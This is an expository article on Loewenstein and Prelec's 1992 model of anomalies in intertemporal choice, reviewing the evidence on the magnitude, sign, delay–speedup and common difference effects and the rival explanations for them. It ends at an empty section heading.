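# Loewenstein and Prelec's model of anomalies in intertemporal choice

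## The standard model of discounting and four patterns of choice it cannot explain

Economists call a choice intertemporal when its costs and benefits fall at different times, as in saving for old age or taking out a loan. For most of the past century they have analysed such choices with one model, the discounted utility model, in which the weight a person gives an outcome shrinks at a steady rate the later it comes. In *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* (1992), George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec listed four ways in which people's choices depart from that model and proposed a replacement to account for them.

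The idea of listing anomalies came from research on risky choice. The standard model there is expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. By 1992 economists had a well-known set of anomalies, choices that violate the theory's axioms, and these had shaped much of the later research. Loewenstein and Prelec thought that work on choice over time had lagged partly because nobody had assembled a similar set. However, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in their review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, that many of the famous anomalies under risk break a principle that people think they ought to follow, whereas people who make the anomalous choices over time mostly see nothing wrong with them.

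### The discounted utility model

Paul Samuelson proposed the model in a five-page article in 1937. Earlier writers had explained patience and impatience by a crowd of motives: the wish to leave something to one's children, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life, the pull of a pleasure close at hand. Samuelson compressed all of them into one number. In his model a person at time t values a stream of consumption c running from t to T at

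U = Σ φ(k) · u(c at time t + k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, T − t, with φ(k) = 1/(1 + ρ)^k.

Here u is the utility of one period's consumption, ρ is the discount rate, and φ(k), the discount function, is the weight on an outcome k periods away, with φ(0) = 1. If ρ is 5 per cent a year, utility one year off counts for about 0.95 of utility now, and utility ten years off for about 0.61. Samuelson called it arbitrary to assume that people behave this way. Economists adopted the model despite his reservations because it was simple, and its standing rose again in 1960 when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from plausible-looking axioms.

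The formula rests on several psychological assumptions. It uses a single ρ for everything, so a large sum and a small one, or a prize and a bill, lose value with delay at the same rate. That rate is also constant, so a year's wait reduces value by the same proportion whether it starts today or in 2050. Finally, the person cares only about total consumption at each date, so the wording of an offer should make no difference. They would judge an offer to give up $5,000 today for $10,000 in five years by its effect on their whole consumption plan, a requirement that Frederick and colleagues call integration.

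Testing the model requires a discount rate, which researchers usually estimate by finding two dated sums that a person considers equally good. If x now is as good as y after t years, then x = y · e^(−rt), and the implied discount rate is r = ln(y/x)/t. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $120 in a year has an implied rate of ln(1.2), or about 18 per cent with continuous compounding, equivalent to 20 per cent compounded once a year. This is a rate for dollars. It equals the rate for utility only if utility rises in proportion to the money and the person consumes the money when it arrives. Proportionality is a decent approximation for sums that are small relative to a person's total consumption, so if the model is right, the implied rate should be roughly the same for any modest sum.

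### The four patterns

People's answers do not fit the standard model. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, illustrate each of Loewenstein and Prelec's patterns with an example based on $500 and a 10 per cent premium for waiting a year.

A person shows the *magnitude effect* if they take $500 now over $550 in a year but prefer $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. The premium for waiting is 10 per cent in both cases, so a single discount rate cannot produce both choices. Diminishing marginal utility would have the opposite effect in the standard model. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a person should want a proportionally larger premium on the larger sum.

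The *sign effect*, or gain–loss asymmetry, appears when the same person would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, and would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. The first choice implies a yearly discount rate above 10 per cent and the second implies a rate below it, which again violates the assumption that a single rate applies to all outcomes.

In the *delay–speedup asymmetry*, which Loewenstein demonstrated experimentally in 1988, a person's choice depends on whether the same options are described as delaying a payment or speeding it up. A person who expects $500 now refuses to wait a year for an additional $50. If the same person instead expects $550 in a year, they refuse to give up $50 to have the money now. Both choices are between $500 now and $550 in a year. Choosing differently violates integration, because the two descriptions lead to identical consumption.

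The last pattern is the *common difference effect*. A person prefers $500 now to $550 in twelve months, but prefers $550 in twenty-four months to $500 in twelve. Adding a year to both dates reverses the preference. This contradicts constant discounting however utility relates to money. If q is u($500)/u($550), then choosing the $500 now means that q is greater than φ(1)/φ(0), and choosing the later $550 means that q is less than φ(2)/φ(1). In the standard model both ratios equal 1/(1 + ρ), so q would have to be both above and below the same number. Ruggeri and colleagues call this pattern present bias. The name fits their example but is narrower than the effect, which can in principle arise when neither outcome is immediate.

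### The early evidence

The figures that economists quote most often come from Richard Thaler, who in 1981 asked students how much money they would want later in place of a prize they could have at once. For a one-year wait, the typical answers were $60 in place of $15, $350 in place of $250, and $4,000 in place of $3,000. Frederick and colleagues give the implied rates as 139, 34 and 29 per cent, which is correct with continuous compounding. (Compounded yearly, the rates are 300, 40 and 33 per cent.) Their review also reports $50 as the one-year equivalent of $15. *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2011) explains that two groups answered the $15 question, one for delays of three months, one year and three years, and the other for delays of one month, one year and ten years. The second group wanted $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100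 after ten years, which gives rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. So the rate fell steeply with delay as well as with the size of the prize. Thaler also asked about a traffic fine that the student could pay now or later, and found much lower rates than for prizes.

Thaler's study was small given how heavily it has been relied on. He asked about 60 students about imaginary money and reported medians without significance tests. Answers also varied with the questionnaire. In Andersen and colleagues' tabulation, the one-year discount rate for $250 is 34 per cent in one group and 69 per cent in another, a much wider gap than the one between $250 and $3,000 in the figures usually cited.

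Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989), in *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, used a more systematic design, combining four sums ($40, $200, $1,000 and $5,000) with four delays (six months, one year, two years and four years) and four scenarios (postponing a receipt, postponing a payment, expediting a receipt and expediting a payment). Usable answers came from 204 students of economics and finance. Averaged over the scenarios, the discount rate at six months was 46 per cent for $40, 32 per cent for $200, 29 per cent for $1,000 and 19 per cent for $5,000. At four years the rates were 18, 15, 15 and 11 per cent. Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil rejected the hypothesis of a uniform rate. They favoured the explanations that people attach an implicit risk to anything delayed and want compensation for any change to their financial position. Loewenstein and Prelec offered a different explanation three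 years later.

Both studies had people fill in a blank with a sum of money, and Andersen and colleagues show that this method can easily produce a false anomaly. Suppose a person asks for one extra dollar to wait 30 days, whatever the sum. The implied annual discount rate is 116 per cent on $10 and 12 per cent on $100. If the person also asks for one dollar to wait 181 days for the $10, the rate falls to 19 per cent. The data then show a magnitude effect and a falling discount rate, even though the person is just answering in whole dollars and has no special attitude to large sums or long delays.

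Rounding to the next dollar cannot fully explain the answers of Thaler's students. Someone who applied the $3,000 rate to $15 would ask for $20 in a year, but the median answer was $60. A larger fixed charge for the nuisance of waiting fits better. Adding $40 plus 32 per cent of the original sum to $15, $250 and $3,000 gives about $60, $370 and $4,000, and the reported medians were $60, $350 and $4,000. Three medians are weak evidence for choosing between theories, and these are consistent with more than one account of the magnitude effect.

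The magnitude effect is smaller when real money is at stake. In 2009 Andersen and colleagues offered 198 Danish adults a choice between 1,500 or 3,000 kroner now (roughly $300 or $600) and a larger amount up to a year later, with a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of their choices. They also had each person choose between lotteries to estimate how utility curves with money. After correcting for this curvature, they found a median discount rate of 6.6 per cent for the smaller sum and 4.3 per cent for the larger. The difference disappeared when they added choices in which the earlier payment was 30 days away. These results cast more doubt on the size of the early estimates than on the existence of the effect, since the Danish sums differed by a factor of two and Thaler's by a factor of two hundred.

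### A test in 61 countries

Nearly all of these early participants were students. Ruggeri and colleagues tested the four patterns in 61 countries, using a survey in 40 languages with sums scaled to local incomes. All the choices were hypothetical. They collected 25,877 responses and kept 13,629. Many of the people they excluded failed on more than one count. 9,434 had not completed enough of the survey, 5,870 had answered too fast or otherwise inappropriately, and 6,141 had failed an attention check that asked whether they would rather receive a sum now or pay the same sum in a year.

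Every question offered two options, starting with a choice between about a tenth of average monthly household income now ($500 in the American version) and 10 per cent more in a year. People who took the money now were then offered 20 per cent more to wait and, if they still refused, 50 per cent more. People who chose to wait were offered 2 per cent more and then 1 per cent. The survey repeated this sequence for payments and again for gains ten times as large. The remaining questions depended on each person's earlier answers. In the test of the common difference effect, someone who had turned down $550 but accepted $600 chose between $500 in twelve months and $600 in twenty-four.

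All four patterns appeared in every country. The magnitude effect was the least common, shown by 13.8 per cent of participants. The sign effect was the most common, both overall, at 40.1 per cent, and in 49 of the 61 countries. About 54 per cent of people showed at least one anomaly, 33 per cent showed several, and 2 per cent showed four. Differences between countries explained only 2 per cent of the variance in the magnitude effect and 8 per cent in the common difference effect.

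Ruggeri and colleagues also tested a fifth anomaly, *subadditivity*, in which a person discounts more over two consecutive twelve-month intervals than over the same twenty-four months treated as one interval. They found it in 10.7 per cent of people, ranging from 2.7 per cent in Lebanon to 20.7 per cent in New Zealand, under a stricter criterion than they used for the other four. Loewenstein and Prelec did not list this anomaly in 1992, and it is hard to reconcile with any theory that has a discount function, including theirs and the standard model. If φ gives the weight at each delay, the discount factors for the two twelve-month intervals must multiply to the factor for the whole period.

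Random choice can produce high rates of apparent anomalies. A participant who tossed a coin at every question would show the predicted reversal on a single pair of two-option questions 25 per cent of the time, and the opposite reversal just as often. If the score instead compares where the participant ends up on two of the three-step ladders, chance alone puts the gain ladder above the loss ladder about 41 per cent of the time. With four independent patterns at 25 per cent each, the coin-tosser would show at least one anomaly 68 per cent of the time, which is more than the 54 per cent of real participants who did. That 54 per cent is therefore weak evidence on its own, and so is the presence of every anomaly in every country, since people make careless errors everywhere. Comparing reversals in the predicted direction with reversals in the opposite direction is more informative.

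There is a decent argument that the sign effect is not just a result of careless answers. The survey measured it with the same kind of ladder as the magnitude effect, so careless answers should contribute about equally to both. But one came out at 40 per cent and the other at 14, and carelessness can hardly explain a gap that wide.

By contrast, the survey can miss a magnitude effect because it tests so few rates. A person whose answers match Thaler's medians wants 40 per cent more to wait for $250 and 33 per cent more to wait for $3,000. If the survey offers 20 and 50 per cent with nothing in between, this person refuses 20 and accepts 50 for both sums, so the survey records no magnitude effect. Someone who always takes the money now also gives no inconsistent answers, which may be why most of the anomalies were less common where inflation was high, even though people there discounted more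 steeply. The 13.8 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people discount large sums less than small ones, and it could be too high or too low.

### The form of the 1992 model

Loewenstein and Prelec's replacement keeps the outline of Samuelson's formula and changes what goes into it. For outcomes x₁, x₂, … at delays t₁, t₂, …, the total value is

V = Σ v(xᵢ) · φ(tᵢ).

Loewenstein and Prelec replace the utility of total consumption with a value function v, which applies to each gain or loss separately and measures it from a reference point, such as the status quo or what the person expected. The discount function φ no longer has to shrink by the same proportion every year. The elasticity of v, which is the percentage change in value for a 1 per cent change in the outcome, explains the magnitude and sign effects. The value function also explains the delay–speedup asymmetry, together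 with a shift in the reference point. The discount function, for which Loewenstein and Prelec chose a form called the generalized hyperbola, explains the common difference effect.

A single answer to a question like Thaler's cannot show whether the discount function φ or the value function v is responsible. If someone is indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, then v(15) = φ(1) · v(60). A steeply falling φ could explain this, but so could a v that makes $60 worth little more than $15. Separating the two explanations requires choices that vary the sum and the delay one at a time.

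## Why the size and sign of an outcome change the discount rate

In Loewenstein and Prelec's model, a person applies the same discount function φ to $15 and to $3,000, and to a prize and a fine. The implied discount rates still differ because the elasticity of the value function v varies with the size and sign of the outcome.

### Elasticity

Elasticity is ε(x) = x·v′(x)/v(x), so at an elasticity of 0.5, 1 per cent more money adds about half a per cent to value. Waiting a year reduces value by a fixed percentage, through φ, and the lower the elasticity, the more extra money it takes to make up for that. As long as elasticity is roughly constant between the two sums, the implied discount rate is the rate at which φ falls divided by ε. If φ falls by 22 per cent a year (continuously compounded), an elasticity of 1 gives an implied rate of 22 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5 gives 44 per cent.

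So the magnitude effect requires elasticity to rise with the size of the sum. To see this more exactly, suppose x now is as good as a larger sum y after a delay t. Then v(x) = φ(t)·v(y), or v(y)/v(x) = 1/φ(t). Now multiply both sums by some number a greater than 1. The magnitude effect means that the person comes to prefer the later sum, so v(ax) < φ(t)·v(ay), and therefore

v(ay)/v(ax) > v(y)/v(x).

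Going from ax to ay increases value by a larger proportion than going from x to y, even though the proportional increase in money is the same. If this holds for sums of every size, the elasticity of v rises with the size of the sum. Power functions, v(x) = x^b, lack this property, although they are a popular choice for v. Their elasticity is b everywhere, so the ratio of values is (y/x)^b whatever a is.

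The sign effect requires v to be more elastic for losses than for gains. Someone who is indifferent between gaining x now and gaining y later would rather pay x now than pay y later, so v(x) = φ(t)·v(y) but v(−x) > φ(t)·v(−y). Because v(−x) and v(−y) are both negative, the ratio v(−y)/v(−x) is greater than 1/φ(t), which equals v(y)/v(x). Simple loss aversion cannot produce this difference. If losses hurt λ times as much as gains please, so that v(−x) = −λ·v(x), then λ cancels out of the ratio and the person discounts losses exactly as they discount gains.

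As an illustration, let φ(1 year) = 0.8 and let v(x) = √x + 0.05x for gains. A gain of $100 then has a value of 15. A year's delay reduces this to 12, which is the value of about $71 now, so the person wants a premium of 40 per cent for waiting. A gain of $10,000 in a year is worth about $7,830 now, a premium of 28 per cent. The elasticity of v is 0.67 at $100 and 0.92 at $10,000. For a loss of size x, let the value be −2(√x + 0.2x). Owing $100 in a year is then as bad as paying about $76 now, a premium of 31 per cent. This is lower than the 40 per cent for gains because the linear term has a larger weight; the factor of 2 has no effect on the premium. Owing $10,000 carries a premium of about 26 per cent, so this value function produces a magnitude effect for losses too.

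The premium in this example cannot fall below 25 per cent, however large the sum, because Loewenstein and Prelec assume, as in prospect theory, that each extra dollar of gain adds less value than the one before. The value of the last dollar is then always below the average value per dollar, which keeps elasticity below 1. This limits how much of the magnitude effect the model can explain. To fit Thaler's one-year medians for $15 and $3,000 with a single φ, v(60)/v(15) has to equal v(4,000)/v(3,000), and diminishing sensitivity caps the second ratio at 4/3. So $60 could be worth at most a third more than $15. This would require a lot of curvature over such small sums, which suggests that something besides the value function contributes to the very high discount rates on them.

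### A mistaken correction

Loewenstein and Prelec were right that elasticity rises with the size of the outcome, though this was disputed in print for a while. In *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005) alleged four errors in the 1992 paper and argued, as one of them, that elasticity should fall with size. They correctly derived the inequality above and objected that Loewenstein and Prelec had printed it the wrong way round. But they then mistakenly concluded that ln v is a concave function of ln x. The inequality makes it convex, so the slope of the curve, which is the elasticity, rises.

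The note appeared in a journal in 2006. In *Increasing elasticity of the value function in the Loewenstein-Prelec theory* (2007), al-Nowaihi and Dhami withdrew the allegation and proved that elasticity lies between zero and one, but stood by their other points. In *A value function that explains the magnitude and sign effects* (2009), they supplied a simple formula with both required properties, which Loewenstein and Prelec's readers had lacked.

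Of the three remaining allegations, one concerns the derivation of the generalized hyperbola and two concern an example about saving. In that example, al-Nowaihi and Dhami restored a pair of brackets, which left the conclusions unchanged. They also argued that a person whose consumption always falls short of the reference level should spend everything at the last possible date, whereas Loewenstein and Prelec had allowed any single date. Their argument about the date looks wrong because it counts the shortfall only on the day the person spends the money, but the person falls short on every other day too. When the interest rate is close to zero, spending early is better because φ gives more weight to earlier reductions in the shortfall.

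### Measuring the value function

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon (2013), in *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice*, tested the explanation of the sign effect. They asked 65 students in Rotterdam about hypothetical gains and losses of up to €500. Some questions combined money now with money in a year, which let them estimate the curvature of the value function v separately from the discount function φ. They found that v was close to a straight line for gains and more elastic for losses, as Loewenstein and Prelec had assumed. Losses weighed about 1.3 times as much as gains.

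However, the model fitted much better once Abdellaoui and colleagues also allowed φ to differ between gains and losses, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. On their estimates, an outcome five years away keeps about 56 per cent of its weight if it is a gain and 70 per cent if it is a loss. The students' median present value for €300 in a year was €271.50, whether they were to receive it or pay it. For €500 in five years, the median was €296.50 for a gain and €390.50 for a loss. Elasticity alone does not easily explain a sign effect that is missing at one year and so large at five. The medians are fairly coarse, since the program narrowed down each answer in only five steps, but two discount functions explain them more easily than one.

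This experiment provides much less evidence about the magnitude effect. Abdellaoui and colleagues used an exponential value function, (1 − e^(−μx))/μ for gains. When μ is positive, its elasticity, μx/(e^(μx) − 1), falls from about 1 as sums get larger, although they wrote that it rises. With diminishing sensitivity, their function therefore implies that people discount large gains more than small ones. But their second experiment, in which 50 students in Paris each had a one-in-twenty chance of playing one choice for real money, does show a magnitude effect. The median student valued €50 in two years at €20 now, €100 at €45 and €200 at €99, which is 40, 45 and just under 50 per cent of the later sum.

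### Large and small losses

If elasticity rises with size for losses as well as for gains, people should discount large losses less than small ones. Researchers have studied losses far less than gains (Mansell, Li and Hardisty, *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*), and the results conflict. Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, found that the magnitude effect disappears or reverses for losses. Almost everyone wants gains immediately, but some people would also rather take losses immediately. Hardisty attributes this to dread, meaning that they dislike waiting for a loss more than they enjoy looking forward to a gain.

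A preference for paying early is a bigger problem for the 1992 model than a missing magnitude effect. As long as φ is below 1 and a larger loss is worse than a smaller one, the model implies that everyone would rather pay £10 later than now. Elasticity can lower the implied discount rate towards the rate at which φ falls, but it cannot make the discount rate negative. Dread may be an unpleasant experience during the wait that should count as a separate outcome, but counting it would add something to the model that v and φ do not contain.

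Hardisty, Appelt and Weber (2013), in *Good or Bad, We Want it Now*, propose that people want to get any outcome over with, good or bad, and that waiting has a fixed psychological cost. Suppose that value is proportional to money, that φ(1 year) is 0.8 and that waiting costs the equivalent of $4. A gain of $10 in a year is then worth $8 − $4 = $4 now, and a gain of $1,000 is worth $796, so there is a strong magnitude effect. Owing $10 in a year is as bad as paying $8 + $4 = $12 now, while owing $1,000 is as bad as paying $804. This person would pay extra to clear the small debt but would put off the large one, which is a reversed magnitude effect. The same person also discounts losses less than gains. A single fixed cost replaces two assumptions about elasticity, and it is close to the fixed charge that fits Thaler's medians.

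Other experiments find the ordinary magnitude effect for losses. Anvari, Verdeș and Marchiori (2022), in *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, ran four online studies in Britain, each with 261 to 593 participants. Participants imagined that, because of a tax error, either the government owed them money or they owed the government. They stated what bonus or fee would make a three-month delay as good as settling immediately. Half answered in pounds and half as a percentage. The table shows the average premium on the small sum minus that on the large one, in percentage points, so a positive number indicates a magnitude effect.

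| Study | Sums | Gains, in pounds | Gains, in per cent | Losses, in pounds | Losses, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £15 and £1,500 | 43 | 32 | 31 | 7 |
| 2 | £15 and £1,500 | 71 | 33 | – | – |
| 3 | £45 and £1,300 | 40 | 8 | 8 | −38 |
| 4 | £12 and £750 | – | – | 21 | −6 |

All three studies of losses show a magnitude effect when people answered in pounds. Anvari and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier reversals to a difference in method. Hardisty's participants could choose to pay more now to avoid a smaller payment later, but their own participants could not name a fee below zero. Someone who would pay £20 now to avoid paying £15 later had to answer zero, the same as someone who did not care when they paid. In the three studies of losses, 33, 43 and 46 per cent of people answered zero, compared with less than 10 per cent for gains. If the wish to pay early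 is stronger for small debts, the floor at zero raises the average premium on small debts more than on large ones, and can turn a reversed magnitude effect into an ordinary one. Anvari and colleagues repeated the analysis without the people who answered zero, but that cannot recover the negative answers some of them would have given.

Breuer, Soypak and Steininger (2024), in *Conventional or reverse magnitude effect for negative outcomes*, suggest that both patterns could be real. Theories based on the utility of money and theories based on costs both predict the usual magnitude effect for gains, but they make different predictions for losses. Breuer and colleagues argue that the framing of the choice determines which of the two considerations matters more to people. If so, no single value function will fit people's choices about losses.

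### Pounds or per cent

The table also shows that the magnitude effect shrank in every comparison when people answered in per cent. With that wording, only Study 2 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero. The effect also shrank in Studies 3 and 4 when Anvari and colleagues looked only at each person's first answer, which suggests that percentages don't just help people notice when their two answers are inconsistent. For gains in Study 3, the gap between the small and large sums was 60 points when people answered in pounds and about −2 when they answered in per cent.

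Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, had already found this with choices between two options. Their first experiment offered 373 people hypothetical choices between taking $700 or $70,000 now and investing it for one or three years, at interest rates of 4, 8 and 16 per cent. When the offer stated the return in dollars, people chose to wait 34 percentage points more often for the large sum than for the small one. When it stated an interest rate, the gap was 16 points. A second experiment had 630 people and delays of up to ten years. When all its offers were worded as investments, the gap was 35 points if the return was stated in dollars, 21 if it was stated as the total percentage earned and 12 if it was stated as a yearly interest rate.

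Almost all of the change came from the small sum. In the second experiment, with a one-year delay, 23 per cent of people were willing to invest $700 when they saw the return in dollars, and 50 per cent when they saw an interest rate. For $70,000 the figures were 66 and 65 per cent. Read and colleagues' explanation is that people who think about the difference in dollars will be more patient with large sums, even if they have no particular value function. Four per cent of $700 is only $28, which does not look worth a year's wait, whereas 4 per cent of $70,000 is $2,800. Seeing an interest rate draws their attention away from that difference. People who saw an interest rate also became less patient as the delay grew, the opposite of the usual finding that implied discount rates fall with delay.

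A fixed value function cannot explain any of this, because the sums and dates are the same under every wording. Read and colleagues' first experiment also counts against a possible defense of the 1992 model, that the wording shifts the reference point so that people evaluate the extra $5,600 on its own and not the full $75,600. The experiment included both descriptions, and the magnitude effect was practically identical in the two. The interest-rate wording still left an effect of 12 to 16 points. Rising elasticity could account for this remainder, but so could people working out the dollar amounts for themselves.

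### Reward per unit of time

Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, derive both effects without any curvature in the value function. They consider an animal or person that tries to earn as much as possible per unit of time. Suppose an opportunity pays r and takes time t, and that between such opportunities the person spends time T and earns R. Taking the opportunity each time gives an overall rate of (r + R)/(t + T). An immediate reward s would give (s + R)/T. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the value of the delayed reward, and dividing by r gives the fraction of its value that survives the delay:

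s/r = (1 − at/r)/(1 + t/T), where a = R/T.

*A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* contains a formula of the same form, in which *T* is the period of past experience a person uses to estimate what they normally earn. The term *at* is what they could have earned elsewhere during the wait. It does not depend on *r*, so it reduces a small reward by a larger proportion than a large one. For losses, *r* is negative, so the term changes sign relative to *r* and the fraction increases.

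If a person normally earns 5 points every 10 minutes and the delay is also 10 minutes, the reward-rate account predicts that a reward of 10 points keeps 25 per cent of its value and a reward of 100 keeps 47.5 per cent. A loss of 10 keeps 75 per cent and a loss of 100 keeps 52.5 per cent. The account therefore predicts that people discount losses less than gains, and large losses more than small ones. The 1992 model predicts the opposite for large and small losses, so the disputed evidence on losses is an obvious place to compare the two. Reversed magnitude effects like Hardisty's favour the reward-rate account over the 1992 model, but the fixed-cost account also predicts them.

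A better test would change what people can earn elsewhere while they wait. According to the formula, the magnitude and sign effects should both grow with a, disappear when a is zero, and reverse when people are losing points on average. Neither the 1992 model nor a fixed cost of waiting predicts this. The account can also be tested in animals, because any forager that maximizes its rate of reward should show the magnitude effect. According to the review *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, researchers had observed the effect only in humans, which counts against the account as a general theory.

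It is also unclear why the formula should apply to surveys about money. A rat waiting at a lever cannot forage elsewhere, but a person who agrees to take $550 in a year can keep working until then. The wait costs them no earnings, so the term that produces both effects should drop out, unless people carry over a habit from situations in which waiting uses up their time.

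## Delaying an outcome and speeding it up

The delay–speedup asymmetry needs a different explanation, because the size and sign of the outcomes stay the same and only the person's expectation changes.

Loewenstein's evidence came from three experiments in *Frames of Mind in Intertemporal Choice* (1988). In the first, he asked people about the same immediate and delayed consumption in three ways, and their time preferences differed with the method. The other two replicated the result, the last with real choices. In the most quoted example, as Frederick and colleagues report it, people who expected to wait a year for a video recorder would pay $54 on average to have it immediately, while people who expected it immediately demanded $126 to wait a year.

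The pattern reverses for payments. Appelt, Hardisty and Weber's *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (2011) tabulates the average yearly discount rates from two earlier studies. In Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil's data, the rate was 27 per cent for delaying a receipt and 18 per cent for speeding one up, but 17 per cent for delaying a payment and 24 per cent for speeding one up. The corresponding rates in a 1993 study by Marjorie Shelley were 20, 15, 11 and 18 per cent. In both studies, people wanted more to accept a change they disliked, such as a later receipt or an earlier payment, than they would give for the opposite change.

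The video recorder figures could be just another instance of a well-known pricing gap, in which people ask more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it. But the asymmetry also appears in choices between two fixed options, which avoid this problem because nobody has to name a price. Scholten and Read (2013), in *Time and Outcome Framing in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, offered Portuguese adults hypothetical choices such as €85 now or €115 in six months. About 35 per cent chose to wait if they were entitled to the €85 now, 59 per cent if they were entitled to the €115 later, and 42 per cent if they had no prior entitlement. People leaned towards whatever they already expected in seven of the eight pairs of sums.

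### The 1992 explanation

Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation uses only a reference point and loss aversion. Receiving money when expected has no value in itself, because it leaves the person at the reference point. If the person agrees to wait, not receiving the money today counts as a loss, and receiving the later sum counts as a gain at its own date. The person agrees only if the discounted gain makes up for the loss. Since losses weigh more than gains, the later sum has to be larger than if the person had not been expecting any money.

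Suppose that someone who expects neither payment is indifferent between $100 now and $150 in a year, that value is proportional to money, and that losses weigh 2.5 times as much as gains. Then φ(1 year) is 2/3. If this person expects the $100 now, losing it has a value of −250, and it takes $375 in a year to make up for that. For payments the person owes, avoiding the bill today is a gain and the bill next year is a loss, which weighs more. The person will therefore accept little or no increase in the bill in return for the delay.

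Loewenstein and Prelec called the asymmetry "a classic framing effect" that no normative theory could allow, since both descriptions lead to the same consumption. Letting the discount rate vary with the delay or the size of the sum doesn't explain the asymmetry, because both are the same in the two descriptions. In real life an expectation can change the consequences, for instance if someone has already bought tapes for the video recorder, but that hardly applies to a hypothetical €85.

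### Paying people to be paid sooner

Scholten and Read point out that the same arithmetic gives a strange result when a person speeds up a receipt. Someone who gives up $150 expected in a year suffers a loss of 2.5 × 150, multiplied by the discount factor of 2/3, so they would demand $250 today. That is an extra $100 for getting their money a year early, whereas people in experiments generally accept less money to have it sooner. The model also implies that this person would put off paying a $100 bill for a year only if it fell to $60 or less.

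The weight of 2.5 is illustrative. With the weight of 1.3 that Abdellaoui and colleagues estimated, the person asks for $195 to delay the $100 and accepts $130 now in place of the $150, both of which are reasonable. But the lower weight gives reasonable answers only when the wait is long or the person is impatient. To take the money early, the person demands λφ times the expected sum, where λ is the weight on losses, and this is more than the full sum whenever φ is greater than 1/λ. At a delay of one day φ is practically 1, so even with a weight of 1.3, someone who expects $100 tomorrow would turn down $120 today.

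The problem is the assumption that a missed receipt hurts as much as a payment of the same size. Scholten and Read cite Thaler's example of a man who mows his own lawn to save the $8 a neighbour's son would charge, but would refuse $20 to mow an identical lawn next door. Paying $8 bothers him more than failing to earn $20. Scholten and Read also find it implausible that anyone feels frustrated because something good arrives early.

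### Gaining and losing time

Scholten and Read suggest that what people gain or lose is time. Their account builds on the tradeoff model, which they proposed in 2010 and which Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024), in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, developed further. In the tradeoff model a person does not weight each outcome by its delay but compares two differences, how much more money and how much more waiting. They are indifferent between a receipt x now and a larger receipt y after a delay t when

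κ · w(t) = v(y) − v(x),

where w is the subjective length of the delay and κ converts it into units of value. Both v and w are logarithmic in form, so each extra dollar or day matters less than the one before.

This basic model explains several anomalies without relying on the elasticity of v. People are more patient with large sums because going from $1,000 to $1,500 adds more value than going from $100 to $150, while the value of the waiting time is the same. Loss aversion makes the extra $50 on a bill matter more but does not change the value of the time, so it produces the sign effect, which it could not do in the 1992 model. Implied discount rates fall with delay because the second year of waiting feels shorter than the first.

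To explain the delay–speedup asymmetry, Scholten and Read add the assumption that people give extra weight to time they lose and less weight to time they gain. Delaying a receipt loses time, and so does speeding up a payment. In the example above, let value be proportional to money and let a year's wait be worth $50. If lost time counts 1.5 times and gained time 0.8 times, the person asks for $175 in a year in place of $100 now, and accepts $110 now in place of $150 in a year. However small the weight on gained time, they never ask for more than $150 now in place of the later $150, because getting money sooner always counts as an advantage.

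Scholten and Read tested seven models on three sets of data. The first was the 64 average discount rates in Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil's study. For the second, 280 Portuguese adults filled in the sum that would make two options equally good, with or without an expectation about the date. Scholten and Read dropped people whose answers were inconsistent, leaving 190. The third was the choice experiment described earlier, with 298 people. Scholten and Read predicted each data point from a model fitted to all the others, which penalizes models that only fit noise. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for five of the models. The columns use different units, so errors can be compared only within a column.

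| Model | Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil's rates | New fill-in answers | New choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant discounting | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Hyperbolic discounting with loss aversion | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Basic tradeoff model | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Tradeoff model, gains and losses of money | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Tradeoff model, gains and losses of time | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The second row is the closest to Loewenstein and Prelec's model, but it is a weakened version. Its value function is a straight line on each side of zero, so it cannot produce the magnitude or sign effects, both of which are in the data. Its errors are therefore weak evidence of how the full 1992 model would have done. Comparing the last two rows is fairer because they differ only in what people gain or lose. Time did better in all three tests, though only slightly in the third. It also better predicted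 a separate practice question in each of the two new experiments.

The fitted weights are stronger evidence against the 1992 explanation. When the money version of the tradeoff model is fitted to the choice data, a loss has 3.3 times the weight of a gain, but a missed receipt has only 1.04 times the weight of an ordinary one. Loewenstein and Prelec's explanation requires these two ratios to be equal.

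The averages from the fill-in experiment allow a more direct check. With value proportional to money, the 1992 model implies that an expectation shifts every answer by a factor of exactly λ. Dividing the answers with an expectation by those without one (or the reverse for payments) gives the λ that each case would need:

| Change of date | €100, six months | €900, six months | €100, two years | €900, two years |
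|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a receipt | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| Speeding up a receipt | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Delaying a payment | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Speeding up a payment | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.39 |

All of these are far below 2.5, and a curved value function would bring them even closer to 1. They also differ by row in a way that a single λ cannot explain. The expectation matters in every column when people lose time, as in the first and last rows, but makes almost no difference when they gain time by putting off a bill. Speeding up a receipt over two years does not fit this pattern neatly. Each group had only 30 to 61 people, so the individual numbers are rough.

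### Reasons in order

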